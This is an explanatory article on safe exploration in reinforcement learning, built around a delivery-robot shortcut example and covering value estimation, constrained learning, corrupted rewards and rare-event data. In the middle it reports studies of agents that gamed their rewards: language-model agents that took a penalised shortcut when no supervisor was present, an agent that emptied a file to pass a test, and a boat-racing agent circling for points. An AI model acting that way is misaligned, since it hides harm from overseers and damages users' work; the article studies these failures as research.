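# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning when rewards are sparse and noisy: how a learner comes to rate a hazard as beneficial

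## Rewards, hazards and exploration: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being given the right answers in advance. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher scores. Engineers have applied the method to problems including board games, robot control and energy storage. The program finds out what an action is worth by taking it, so it can do damage while learning. *Safe exploration* is the study of how to keep that damage small. The problem is hardest when harm is rare, or when scores vary so much that a few of them tell the learner little, because a dangerous action can then look like a good one for a long time.

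### How a learner values its actions

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in some *state*, a description of its situation, such as a delivery robot's position and battery charge. It picks an *action*, which leads to a new state and a *reward*, a single number. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. The learner's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, $\pi$.

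The quantity that the learner tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. One can read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so distant rewards may never arrive. In an example with $\gamma = 0.99$ from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 at the end of a 15-step route and 0.84 at the end of a 17-step route, so the learner prefers the quicker route. Discounting also shrinks harm. With the same $\gamma$, a loss of 200 that arrives 500 steps after the action that caused it counts for about 1.3.

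The *value* of an action is the average return that follows if the learner takes the action in a given state and keeps to its policy from then on:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,]$$

The value of a state, $V_\pi(s)$, is the same average when the policy chooses the first action too. A learner that does not know how its world works cannot calculate these averages. It has to estimate them from samples. It could wait until the end of each attempt, add up what it received and average the totals over many attempts, but each total is a sum of many random rewards, and Murphy points out that estimates made this way have very high variance. The common alternative is to correct the estimate after every single step. This is the one-step temporal-difference rule:

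$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between a better-informed estimate of the state's value and the old one. The better-informed estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The step size $\eta$ sets the fraction of the error that each update corrects. Sutton (1988) introduced this family of methods and gave the first formal results about it. Q-learning, a widely used version, applies the same correction to the values of actions and uses the highest estimated action value in the next state as that state's value.

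Because the rule computes one estimate from another, information moves backwards slowly. Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 at the far end, $\gamma = 0.9$ and every estimate starting at zero. After one attempt, only the last move has a nonzero value, 1. After the second, the move before it has a value of 0.9, and after the third, the move before that has a value of 0.81. When a harm occurs several steps after its cause, information about it moves back through the estimates in the same way, along with any errors in the later estimates.

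### The shortcut

A small invented example will serve from here on. A delivery robot chooses each morning between two roads. The safe route pays 0. The shortcut pays +1 with probability 0.99, and with probability 0.01 the robot has an accident and the payoff is −200. The shortcut's true value is its mean:

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-200) = -1.01$$

The standard deviation of the shortcut's reward, which measures how widely outcomes spread around their mean, is about 20. Ninety-nine trips in 100 give a reward of +1, and none gives a reward close to the mean of −1.01. The two roads would have the same mean reward if the shortcut had one accident in 201 trips, so its actual rate of one in 100 is about twice the break-even rate.

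Suppose the robot applies the temporal-difference rule with a step size of 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0. Each trip ends the episode, so there is no next state to consider. One clean trip raises the estimate for the shortcut to 0.1, a second raises it to 0.19, and twenty in a row raise it to 0.88. The rule is working as designed, but each update has moved the estimate further from the true value. When the accident comes, it lowers the estimate to about −19, which is far too low. If the robot kept using the shortcut anyway, 29 more clean trips would bring the estimate above zero again.

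### Why the learner has to explore

A *greedy* learner, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, can get stuck. If its initial estimate for a good road is too low, it never drives down that road and so never corrects the estimate. Q-learning with a table of values provably reaches the correct values if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate and the learner never stops trying every action in every state, including the dangerous actions.

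Random exploration is the simplest way to meet this requirement. Under the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, the learner takes the best-looking action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise picks one at random. In Murphy's table for two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the worse-looking action has a probability of 0.05 whether the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. The rule therefore samples an action that looks terrible as often as one that looks nearly as good as the best. A robot that explored this way would take the shortcut on one morning in twenty, even if it already had the right values for both roads, and would have an accident about once in 2,000 mornings. Lowering $\epsilon$ over time reduces later exposure but doesn't help in the early period, when the learner knows least.

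A learner can also explore by being optimistic about untried actions. It adds a bonus to its estimate for any action it has rarely taken, or starts all its estimates high, and then chooses the action with the highest estimate. This leads it to try new actions, and it lowers its estimates for those that disappoint. The search is usually better directed than random choice because it sends the learner where it has the least data. This is a safety problem, because a lack of data about a road becomes a reason to take it. The method relies on the learner being able to recover from bad outcomes, since a robot that cannot recover from an accident has no chance to use what it has learnt.

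### Hazards and mistaken estimates

A *hazard* is an action, or a state it leads to, whose true expected value is lower than that of an available safe option because of the harm it can cause. The shortcut is a hazard in this sense even though it usually goes well. Write $h$ for the hazard, $b$ for the safe option, $Q$ for true values and $\hat{Q}$ for the learner's estimates. A *false-safe error* is then the situation in which

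$$Q(s,h) < Q(s,b) \quad \text{but} \quad \hat{Q}(s,h) > \hat{Q}(s,b)$$

The robot makes this error after its first clean trip, when the shortcut's true value is below the safe route's ($-1.01 < 0$) but its estimated value is above it ($0.1 > 0$). The definition concerns the order of the two options, so an estimate of −0.5 for the shortcut would be too high but would not meet the definition, because the robot would still take the safe route. The order can also be wrong because the safe route is underrated. If that route's rewards varied somewhat and a run of bad luck lowered its estimate to −3, the robot would prefer the shortcut even with an accurate estimate of −1.01.

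A *false alarm* is the opposite error, an estimate that rates a good action as worse than it is. If the shortcut's ordinary payoff rises from +1 to +3 and the accidents stay the same, the mean becomes +0.97 and the shortcut is the better road. A robot that has an accident on the first morning will still estimate the shortcut's value at −20 and avoid it.

To trace where such errors come from, it helps to distinguish sparse rewards from sparse harm signals. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly use "sparse reward" for tasks in which, as Murphy defines it, the reward is zero for almost all states and actions, so the learner gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it happens to reach the goal. Its failure is easy to see, because it wanders about and achieves nothing. When the harm signal is sparse, failure is harder to see. The robot's shortcut earns a task reward on nearly every trip,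 so the robot gets plenty of feedback and appears to be doing well, but most short runs of trips don't include the one outcome that makes the shortcut a bad choice. A problem can have both kinds of sparsity. The usual remedy for sparse task rewards, exploring more widely, then takes the learner into more places where it has never yet seen the harm.

The other distinction is between randomness in the world and the learner's ignorance. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has both in a single equation for how the state changes:

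$$x_{t+1} = f^*(x_t, a_t) + w_t$$

Here $f^*$ is the true effect of an action, which the learner does not know, and $w_t$ is noise that would be there even if it did. On the shortcut, whether today's trip ends in an accident is random. The robot also does not know whether the accident rate is one in 100 or one in 1,000, and this matters a great deal, because at one in 1,000 the shortcut would have a mean of about +0.8. More trips reduce the robot's ignorance of the rate but not the randomness of each trip. The more widely single outcomes vary, though, the more of them a learner needs before their average is reliable.

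### Cost as a separate signal

So far, a single number has measured both the robot's success and its accidents. The designer must therefore decide in advance how many ordinary trips equal one accident, in this case 200. Much of the safety literature measures the two separately. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), following a framework it credits to Altman's 1999 work, uses two random signals, a reward for task performance and a *cost* for safety. The cost has its own discount factor, which lets a designer weigh late harm more heavily than late reward.

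The resulting problem is a *constrained Markov decision process*. In the notation of Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, the learner looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards, $J_C$ the expected discounted sum of costs, and $d$ a limit that the designer sets. To apply this to the robot, let an accident have a cost of 1 and every other outcome a cost of 0, and take the −200 out of the reward. The shortcut then has an expected cost of 0.01 per trip. With a limit of 0.005 the robot may not use it every day, but it may toss a fair coin each morning and take the shortcut on heads. That policy satisfies the constraint exactly and still leads to about five accidents in a thousand mornings.

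The limit applies to an average. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) contrasts it with two other requirements. One is stricter, requiring safety at every step, and would rule out the shortcut. The other, a chance constraint, requires the learner to stay within the safe states throughout with at least a stated probability. If that probability were 95%, the robot could use the shortcut only five times in total, since $0.99^5$ is about 0.951. These definitions of "safe" allow different amounts of driving on the same road, and a result proved for one does not carry over to another.

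Separating cost from reward also does not solve the estimation problem. The limit applies to the true expected cost, but the learner does not know the dynamics and has to predict that cost from samples, using a learned function called the *cost critic*. A false-safe error here is a predicted cost below the limit when the true cost is above it. Gao and colleagues describe high-cost states that look "deceptively safe" for this reason, and report that existing methods for constrained problems often violate their constraints during training.

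### The problem as stated in 2016

Safe exploration already had a sizable literature when Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) included it among the five practical research problems about machine learning accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They grouped it with failures that can happen even when the designer has specified the correct objective, because the system acts on too little data or on a model too crude for the task. They described the aim as ensuring that exploratory actions do not have harmful or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. Their example was an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but not with putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

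That wording requires comparing the harm with the value of what the learner finds out, and a learner with a false-safe error will get the comparison wrong. Amodei and colleagues came close to saying this when they criticized standard methods. They observed that $\epsilon$-greedy exploration and the optimistic algorithm R-max do nothing to avoid dangerous situations. They suspected that cleverer methods, which pursue one exploratory plan over many steps, could do more harm than random moves, since a bad plan carried out consistently may be worse than scattered bad actions. They also thought that a little prior knowledge should often be enough to tell which experiments are dangerous. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a book about them instead of buying a tiger.

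Practitioners at the time mostly wrote safeguards by hand. A robot helicopter, for instance, might have a fixed routine that overrides the learned policy and gains altitude whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but they doubted that anyone could list all the possible failures of a learner in charge of a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. To help develop a more general approach, they proposed a set of toy environments whose pitfalls vary but follow enough of a pattern for a capable learner to predict them.

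## How a misjudged hazard differs from a wrong reward and an accepted risk

When the delivery robot has an accident on the shortcut, it may have misjudged the road, or it may have known the odds and taken a road that was worth the risk on average. Or its estimates may be accurate, but its reward may ignore the damage it causes. These cases need different remedies, since more data helps a robot that misjudged the road but not one whose reward is wrong.

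A misjudged hazard differs from a wrong reward and an accepted risk because unlimited, representative samples of the same reward signal would remove the mistake. This test follows from the way Amodei and colleagues distinguish safe exploration from problems with a wrong objective, which leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Samples are representative if they cover every relevant action and outcomes occur as often as they will where the learner is going to act. The test is a thought experiment, so a robot that would need 10,000 trips and 100 accidents to learn the shortcut's value has still made a false-safe error, even though nobody would let it collect the data.

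| Case | Example on the shortcut | Would the samples remove the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-mean noise | A meter adds random errors that average zero | Yes |
| Rare but scored harm | One trip in 100 ends in a loss of 200 | Yes |
| Omitted harm | The robot crushes flower beds and the reward ignores them | No |
| Faulty sensor | The crash sensor misses most accidents | No |
| Accepted risk | The road is worth its accidents on average and the robot knows it | There is no mistake |
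| New setting | The robot learned the road in summer and uses it in winter | Only if the samples include winter |

### Errors that more data would remove

Most theory of reinforcement learning allows for noise of the harmless kind. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which the observed reward $r$ scatters around the true expected reward $R$ with variance $\sigma^2$:

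$$\mathbb{E}[r(s,a)] = R(s,a), \qquad \mathbb{E}[(r(s,a)-R(s,a))^2] = \sigma^2(s,a)$$

The standard deviation of the average of $n$ independent samples is then $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The shortcut's rare accidents are included in $\sigma$, so this formula covers them too. With $\sigma$ at about 20, the average of 10,000 trips has a standard deviation of 0.2, which puts the true mean of −1.01 about five standard deviations below zero. A robot with this much data would almost certainly rank the two roads correctly.

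### Harms that the reward leaves out

Now suppose that the shortcut has no accidents but crosses some flower beds, and that the reward counts only deliveries. Every trip gives a reward of +1, so the robot's estimate approaches +1, which is the correct average, and further trips only make the robot more certain of it. In the notation of the previous section, $\hat{Q}$ equals $Q$, so there is no false-safe error.

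Amodei and colleagues call such damage a negative side effect. Their example is a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. A designer who has thought of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but cannot list everything else that the robot might break. Penalizing all change to the environment would make a list unnecessary, but the robot would then also resist changes that people make.

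Language-model agents that carry out computer tasks can also cause omitted harms. If a developer trains an agent on task success alone, damage that does not affect the success test never lowers the reward, so more training on that reward gives the agent no reason to avoid it. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe an agent asked to append one file to another with a script that can run repeatedly without adding the same text again. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the source file, and it passes the task test. Frontier agents completed 95% of the benchmark's tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm that a separate test checked for. Chen and colleagues built the tasks to elicit harm, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports violations in 15.2% of runs on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and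 in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks. Both studies evaluated existing models. The harms they measured would be omitted harms for an agent trained only on the task test, but neither study shows that an agent misestimated a risk.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained agents on small grid puzzles described in text and recorded a hidden safety score alongside the reward the agent received. In one puzzle, Absent Supervisor, the short path to the goal crosses a penalised tile, but the agent receives the penalty only when a supervisor is present. After training, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. The models showed no such gap before training. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap to a failure of exploration, because the agent settles on the short path before it discovers the safe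 one. That explanation looks incomplete, because the safe path is longer and earns less when the supervisor is away, so even a learner that had sampled both paths thoroughly would take the short one. In one of their experiments, a prompt that encouraged wider exploration delayed the switch to the short path but did not prevent it.

In their Island Navigation puzzle, by contrast, the reward and the safety score are identical, yet the models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. Each step deducts a point, so an attempt that ended quickly in the water scored better than a long one spent wandering, and the training method reinforces the attempts that score best within a group. Reaching the goal would have scored far higher, so samples that included successful routes could correct the mistake, and one training run of the 14-billion-parameter model did learn to reach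 the goal. Learning to walk into the water is the closest of the study's results to a false-safe error. However, the training method compares whole attempts and learns no separate value estimates, so there is no estimate for the water to inspect.

### A sensor that reports the wrong reward

Suppose instead that the reward is meant to count accidents, but the robot's crash sensor misses 60% of them and records those trips as ordinary ones. Accidents then appear on only 0.4% of trips, and the average recorded reward is

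$$0.996 \times 1 + 0.004 \times (-200) = +0.196$$

The true mean is still −1.01. The robot's estimate settles near +0.2, and the robot keeps using the shortcut however many trips it makes.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave this problem a formal model. Each state has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the learner observes

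$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

where the corruption function $C$ can alter the reward differently in each state. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

The problem has no solution without further assumptions. Any world with true reward $\dot{R}$ can be paired with a second world whose true reward is $1-\dot{R}$ and whose corruption function cancels the difference. The learner observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$ over $t$ steps, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. Everitt and colleagues show that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case *regret* of any policy (the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour) is at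 least half that of the worst policy.

Even in environments with no traps, many high-reward states and only a few corrupt ones, Everitt and colleagues could construct cases in which a learner that maximises observed reward loses nearly as much per step as possible. A Bayesian learner that knows about the corruption and aims at the true reward does equally badly. Both learn about a state's reward only while they are in that state, so no other evidence contradicts an inflated reading.

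A learner can still find a state's true reward if it gets evidence about that state while in other states. This evidence can come from a supervisor's choices or an occasional careful human evaluation. If at most $q$ states distort what the learner observes there, it can find the true reward by majority vote among readings from more than $2q$ different states. A single reading is enough if it comes from a state that the designers have secured against corruption. Everitt and colleagues proved that a learner with such readings can find the true rewards in a finite expected time. The proof assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover accidents from which the learner cannot recover.

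Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, assumed more about the corruption and got a practical correction. In their model, the sensor mistakes one reward level for another at fixed rates, which form a *confusion matrix* $\mathbf{C}$. With two levels, $e_+$ is the probability that the higher reward $r_+$ appears as the lower reward $r_-$, and $e_-$ is the probability of the reverse. A learner that knows the rates replaces each observed reward with a surrogate:

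$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(1-e_-)\,r_+ - e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-} & \text{if it observes } r_+ \\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-e_+)\,r_- - e_-\,r_+}{1-e_+-e_-} & \text{if it observes } r_- \end{cases}$$

The surrogate's average equals the true reward. For the robot, $e_+ = 0$ and $e_- = 0.6$. An apparently clean trip still counts as +1, but a recorded accident counts as −501.5, to make up for the accidents the sensor misses. The average becomes $0.996 - 2.006 = -1.01$, which equals the true average.

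Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning with these surrogates converges to the true values, but the surrogates increase variance. Their bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of $1/\det(\mathbf{C})^2$, which is 6.25 for this sensor. Finding the sensor's error rates is a larger difficulty. Their method for estimating them from the rewards works only when an action's true reward is always the same, and the shortcut's true reward varies. A road with an accident rate of 0.4% and a perfect sensor would produce exactly the same readings, so the robot cannot discover the missed accidents from its own rewards.

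Later work relaxed the model. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extended it to continuous rewards, including perturbations that change which policy is best. In the 2025 work on corruption-tolerant Q-learning, an adversary can replace a portion of the rewards with arbitrary values, and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) adds false observations of the next state. Arbitrary corruption is hard to handle when harm is rare. If 1% of the shortcut's rewards became +200, the average would rise to about +1. A learner that discounted extreme rewards to guard against this would risk discounting the real accidents too.

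*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies fixed error rates to language model training, where an automatic checker sometimes accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones. The first of its two corrections constructs an unbiased surrogate reward. The second reweights the training updates and needs only the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers, which an appeals mechanism can estimate during training. Both improved reasoning, and the reweighting was more stable under heavy noise.

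A learner also has to use the extra evidence properly. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, gave language models a game in which one of two buttons earns a point. When the reported points switch to the other button, either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has begun to lie, and both explanations fit the reports equally well. One verified record of a round's real score settles the question. The large models caught a lying scorekeeper almost every time. But a 72-billion-parameter model called an honest scorekeeper a liar in 38% of cases when nothing had changed, and in 58% when the point had moved to the other button. Nik Khah puts less weight on the 58%, because the model also made too many mistakes on those prompts when they stated the answer outright. A learner with this bias could dismiss a true report that a good option had turned bad. The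 models had to answer with a single letter, so the result may not hold for models that can write out their reasoning first.

### Correct estimates that still lead to accidents

If the shortcut's ordinary payoff is 3, its mean payoff is +0.97 even with accidents included, and a robot with exact estimates will take it every morning. More data would not change its choice, because its estimates are already correct. A designer who finds this unacceptable disagrees with the objective, and can change it by giving accidents more weight or by making it risk-averse.

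An accident report alone cannot establish a false-safe error, because an investigator also has to know that the learner's reward signal counted the harm and that the learner rated the action above a safer one. Everitt and colleagues recount a well-known case in which an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. By that account, the agent correctly rated circling as a way to earn a high reward, but the reward was a poor measure of success in the race.

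An estimate that was correct where the learner formed it can also be wrong where the learner uses it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of harsh cleaning materials that work well on factory floors but would do damage in an office. Suppose the shortcut has one accident in 1,000 trips for nine months of the year and one in 100 during the three winter months. A robot that learned the road in summer correctly estimates the shortcut's summer value at about +0.8, but that estimate becomes a false-safe error in winter. Samples from winter would correct it if the robot's description of its state includes the season. Otherwise, the robot can only average over the year, which gives about +0.35, and it will take the shortcut all winter however much data it has.

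### Is safe exploration only low-regret learning?

Some researchers doubt that safe exploration is a separate problem. They propose treating all of learning as one long decision process and measuring the learner's total regret. If a few catastrophes would dominate that total, a low-regret learner has to avoid them while still gathering information it can use later. In their view, safe exploration is then ordinary learning with an unusual distribution of rewards. This approach makes practical sense because a robot that learns about walls from ten collisions is both safer and more efficient than one that needs a million.

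Others start from how people train reinforcement learners in practice. Training usually consists of separate episodes, and a policy is rewarded for gathering information only if that information raises its reward before the episode ends. To make the learner explore for the benefit of later episodes, the designer adds a rule such as $\epsilon$-greedy choice, which often lowers the current episode's reward. On this view, safe exploration means making that added exploration less harmful. People who hold the regret view can accept this, since losses in any episode count towards the total. They disagree more with engineers who want a self-driving car to learn without a single collision and will use whatever they already know about driving to achieve it. Low regret is a weaker standard, because it permits a collision if the value of the information outweighs the harm.

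Much therefore depends on the penalty assigned to an accident. Regret measures accidents and missed opportunities on one scale. With an ordinary payoff of 3, a robot that never tries the shortcut loses 970 over 1,000 mornings, nearly as much as it would lose from five accidents. A designer who still prefers the cautious robot has to change the weights or set a separate limit on accidents, and a learning algorithm cannot make that choice.

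It also matters which reward the regret refers to. The robot that crushes flower beds can have zero regret by its own signal. Everitt and colleagues measure regret in true reward, and their impossibility result then rules out a general guarantee. Where the signal is accurate, guarantees do exist. The one they use, for an optimistic algorithm called UCRL2, limits regret over $t$ steps with high probability to

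$$c\,D\,|\mathcal{S}|\sqrt{t\,|\mathcal{A}|\log t}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $D$ is the environment's diameter, the longest expected time the learner needs to get from one state to another by the quickest policy. If an accident can leave the robot unable to return to the road, $D$ is infinite and the bound places no limit on regret. Low regret may still be the right aim in such an environment, but the bound does not show that the algorithm will achieve it.

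## Sparse signals: why a rare harm goes unseen

Unlimited samples would correct the robot's estimate of the shortcut, but the robot has to pick a road every morning with the few samples it has. Most short runs of trips contain no accident. If each trip goes well with probability 0.99, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{no accident in } n \text{ trips}) = 0.99^n$$

This comes to 90% for 10 trips, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100. In a run without accidents, every reward is +1, so the average is +1 and the sample standard deviation is 0, although the true standard deviation is about 20. A robot that judged its uncertainty by the spread of its samples would therefore be most confident when it had seen none of the harm.

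### Why the error does not shrink steadily

One might expect the chance of a false-safe error to fall with every trip. Suppose that the robot estimates the shortcut's value by the plain average of its rewards. After $n$ trips with $k$ accidents, the rewards add up to

$$(n-k) - 200k = n - 201k$$

The average is above zero, and the robot prefers the shortcut, whenever $n$ is greater than $201k$. After 200 trips, one accident brings the total to −1, so the robot makes the error only if it has had no accidents. After 202 trips, one accident leaves a total of +1, so a robot that has had exactly one accident also makes the error.

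| Trips | Chance of no accident | Chance that the average is above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 200 | 13% | 13% |
| 202 | 13% | 40% |
| 401 | 2% | 9% |
| 403 | 2% | 23% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 3% |

The robot is therefore slightly more likely to be wrong after 202 trips than after 100. The chance of error jumps each time the accumulated gains become large enough to offset one more accident, then falls until the next jump. It goes to zero in the end, but a designer who checks the estimate at one arbitrary point could happen to pick one just after a jump.

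This applies to an average that gives every trip equal weight. With the temporal-difference rule and a fixed step size of 0.1, old trips fade from the estimate, which is almost always above zero when the last 29 trips were clean. If the robot kept driving the shortcut, the estimate would be above zero about 74% of the time, whether after a hundred trips or a million. This is one reason the convergence proof for Q-learning requires a shrinking step size.

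### How many clean trips show that a road is safe

The same calculation can be turned round to ask what a clean record proves. If the true accident rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ clean trips is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians commonly reject a value of $p$ if it would make the record less than 5% likely. A clean record therefore rules out $p$ when

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{that is,} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

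The approximation holds because $\ln 0.05$ is very close to −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. This is the *rule of three*: after $n$ trials without an event, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about $3/n$. After a hundred clean trips, the robot can rule out accident rates above about 3%, but this doesn't show that the shortcut is worth taking, because the break-even rate is 1 in 201. The robot needs 601 clean trips to establish that the accident rate is below that.

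A road as dangerous as the shortcut would have only about a 0.2% chance of passing such a test, which requires 601 trips without an accident. But a road fails the test only when the robot has an accident, which is the event it wanted to avoid. Good roads are also hard to certify. If the true accident rate were 1 in 1,000, the shortcut would be worth taking, but the robot would still have a 45% chance of at least one accident during the 601 trips. After one accident it could continue testing, but it would need about 950 trips in all to reach the same confidence.

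Software testers use a version of this formula in settings where accidents do no harm. Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, searched a video game for dangerous situations by repeating each action often enough to see its rare outcomes. To see an outcome of probability $p$ with confidence $c$, they need $\log(1-c)/\log(1-p)$ repetitions, which is 22 for $p = 0.1$ and $c = 90\%$. For the shortcut, a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident takes 299 trips. The formula also needs $p$ as an input, which a robot on an unfamiliar road doesn't have.

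### The curse of rarity in driving data

Road traffic has the same problem on a much larger scale. In the United States, an average driver has a crash about once in 500,000 miles, and a fatal crash occurs about once in 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would need to drive some 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its fatal crash rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, likewise say that evaluating such a car's safety would take hundreds of millions of miles, which they call impractical.

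Their main concern is what rarity does to learning. A neural network learns by gradient estimation: each data point suggests a small change to the network's weights, and the training program averages the suggestions. Liu and Feng divide the data into ordinary events and safety-critical events, and suppose that the suggestions from ordinary events average out to zero. One could then ignore the ordinary data and still get the right gradient on average. They compare the variance of the usual estimate, $\tilde\mu$, with the variance of an estimate that uses only the critical data, $\hat\mu$, and prove that

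$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\mu) \ge 10^{\,r}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu), \qquad r = -\log_{10} P(\text{critical event})$$

When critical events make up one data point in a million, $r$ is 6, and the usual estimate has at least a million times the variance. Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth with rarity, but their measure of rarity, $r$, is a logarithm, so the factor $10^r$ is one divided by the probability of a critical event.

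The proof of this factor also assumes that the squared size of a suggested change is unrelated to whether the event was critical. Liu and Feng think this is roughly true early in training, when the weights are still random. It is not true where accidents cause much larger updates than ordinary trips, as on the shortcut. There, most of the variance comes from the accidents, so ignoring the clean trips would remove little of it. The theorem therefore best describes a network whose few informative examples are lost among the random effects of many uninformative ones.

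Using only the critical data also requires knowing which data are critical. In a 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng argue that crashes alone would not be enough, because the network must also be trained on near misses in which the car did the right thing. They add that when most situations carry no risk of a crash, the true value of those situations on a crash measure is zero. Most of the corrections to a network that learns action values then come from its random starting weights, noise and errors in generalising. The network can therefore have a low average error across all situations but large errors in the few that carry a risk.

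The shortage gets worse as the cars improve, because a safer car produces fewer of the events it still has to learn from. In the preprint, Liu and Feng called this a "dilemma zone", in which developers need data from large-scale deployment to make the cars safer, but the cars are not yet safe enough to deploy on that scale. They estimated that around a trillion miles of driving would be needed. People in the United States drive about three trillion miles a year, so human driving contains plenty of critical events, although the software would not always have crashed where a person did. Developers can also oversample rare events in simulation, which avoids the risk on the road but depends on how accurate the simulator is.

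### Harm that arrives late

So far, the accident has followed directly from the choice of road. Now suppose the robot passes $k$ more points after turning into the shortcut, and each point is a state with its own value estimate. The robot receives the trip's whole reward as it leaves the last point, which is also when any accident happens. As before, the step size is 0.1, and there is no discounting. A long run of trips without an accident has brought every estimate to +1.

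The first accident lowers the estimate for the last point by $0.1 \times 201 = 20.1$ and changes nothing else. On the next trip the point before it receives a tenth of the bad news, and the turn receives some only after $k$ more trips. If $t$ clean trips follow the accident, the estimate for the turn is

$$\hat{Q}_t = 1 - 20.1 \binom{t}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{\,t-k}$$

With no points in between, the robot's estimate for the turn is −19.1 immediately after the accident, and the robot changes to the safe route the next morning. With two points, it takes the shortcut five more times before the estimate drops below zero. With five points it takes 23 more trips, and with ten it takes 64, with a 47% chance of another accident during those trips. The accident's effect also weakens as it spreads back to the turn, because accident-free trips raise the later estimates again while the earlier ones are still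 falling.

A robot that averaged whole-trip totals would count the accident against the turn at once, but its estimates would have the high variance described earlier. A small step size lengthens the delay, but it is the usual way to keep a noisy estimate steady.

Delay can do more lasting damage if the state description leaves out something that matters. Suppose the shortcut gives its +1 reward at the turn, and its potholes sometimes loosen a wheel, which comes off later on a main road that both routes share. If the state description omits the wheel's condition, "on the main road" is the same state whichever route the robot took. The temporal-difference rule averages the penalties for lost wheels into that state's value and passes the same value back to both routes. The shortcut therefore keeps its advantage of +1 however many wheels the robot loses. Averaging the total reward per trip separately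 for each route would reveal the difference.

### Sparse task rewards lengthen the exposure

A sparse task reward adds to the danger in another way, by keeping the learner out among the hazards for longer. Imagine a corridor with the only reward 45 squares from the closed end where the robot starts. A robot that knows the way needs 45 steps. Before its first success, however, all its estimates are equal, and a robot that steps left or right at random needs about 2,000 steps on average. If every step carries a 0.1% risk of harm, then the chance of meeting harm at least once is

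$$1 - 0.999^{45} \approx 4\% \quad \text{in 45 steps}, \qquad 1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 86\% \quad \text{in 2,000 steps}$$

The risk per step is the same in both cases and is easy to dismiss as small. The robot also learns little from a search that ends without reward, so its next attempt is as random as the last.

The 2022 video-game tests provide some older experimental evidence on sparse rewards and safety. Tappler and colleagues trained agents to play *Super Mario Bros.* using double deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate action values from the screen. They also ran an automatic search through the level and recorded each point where the search reached a fatal situation and had to back up. To test an agent's safety, they placed it at or near these points, let it play 40 steps, and counted how often it lost a life.

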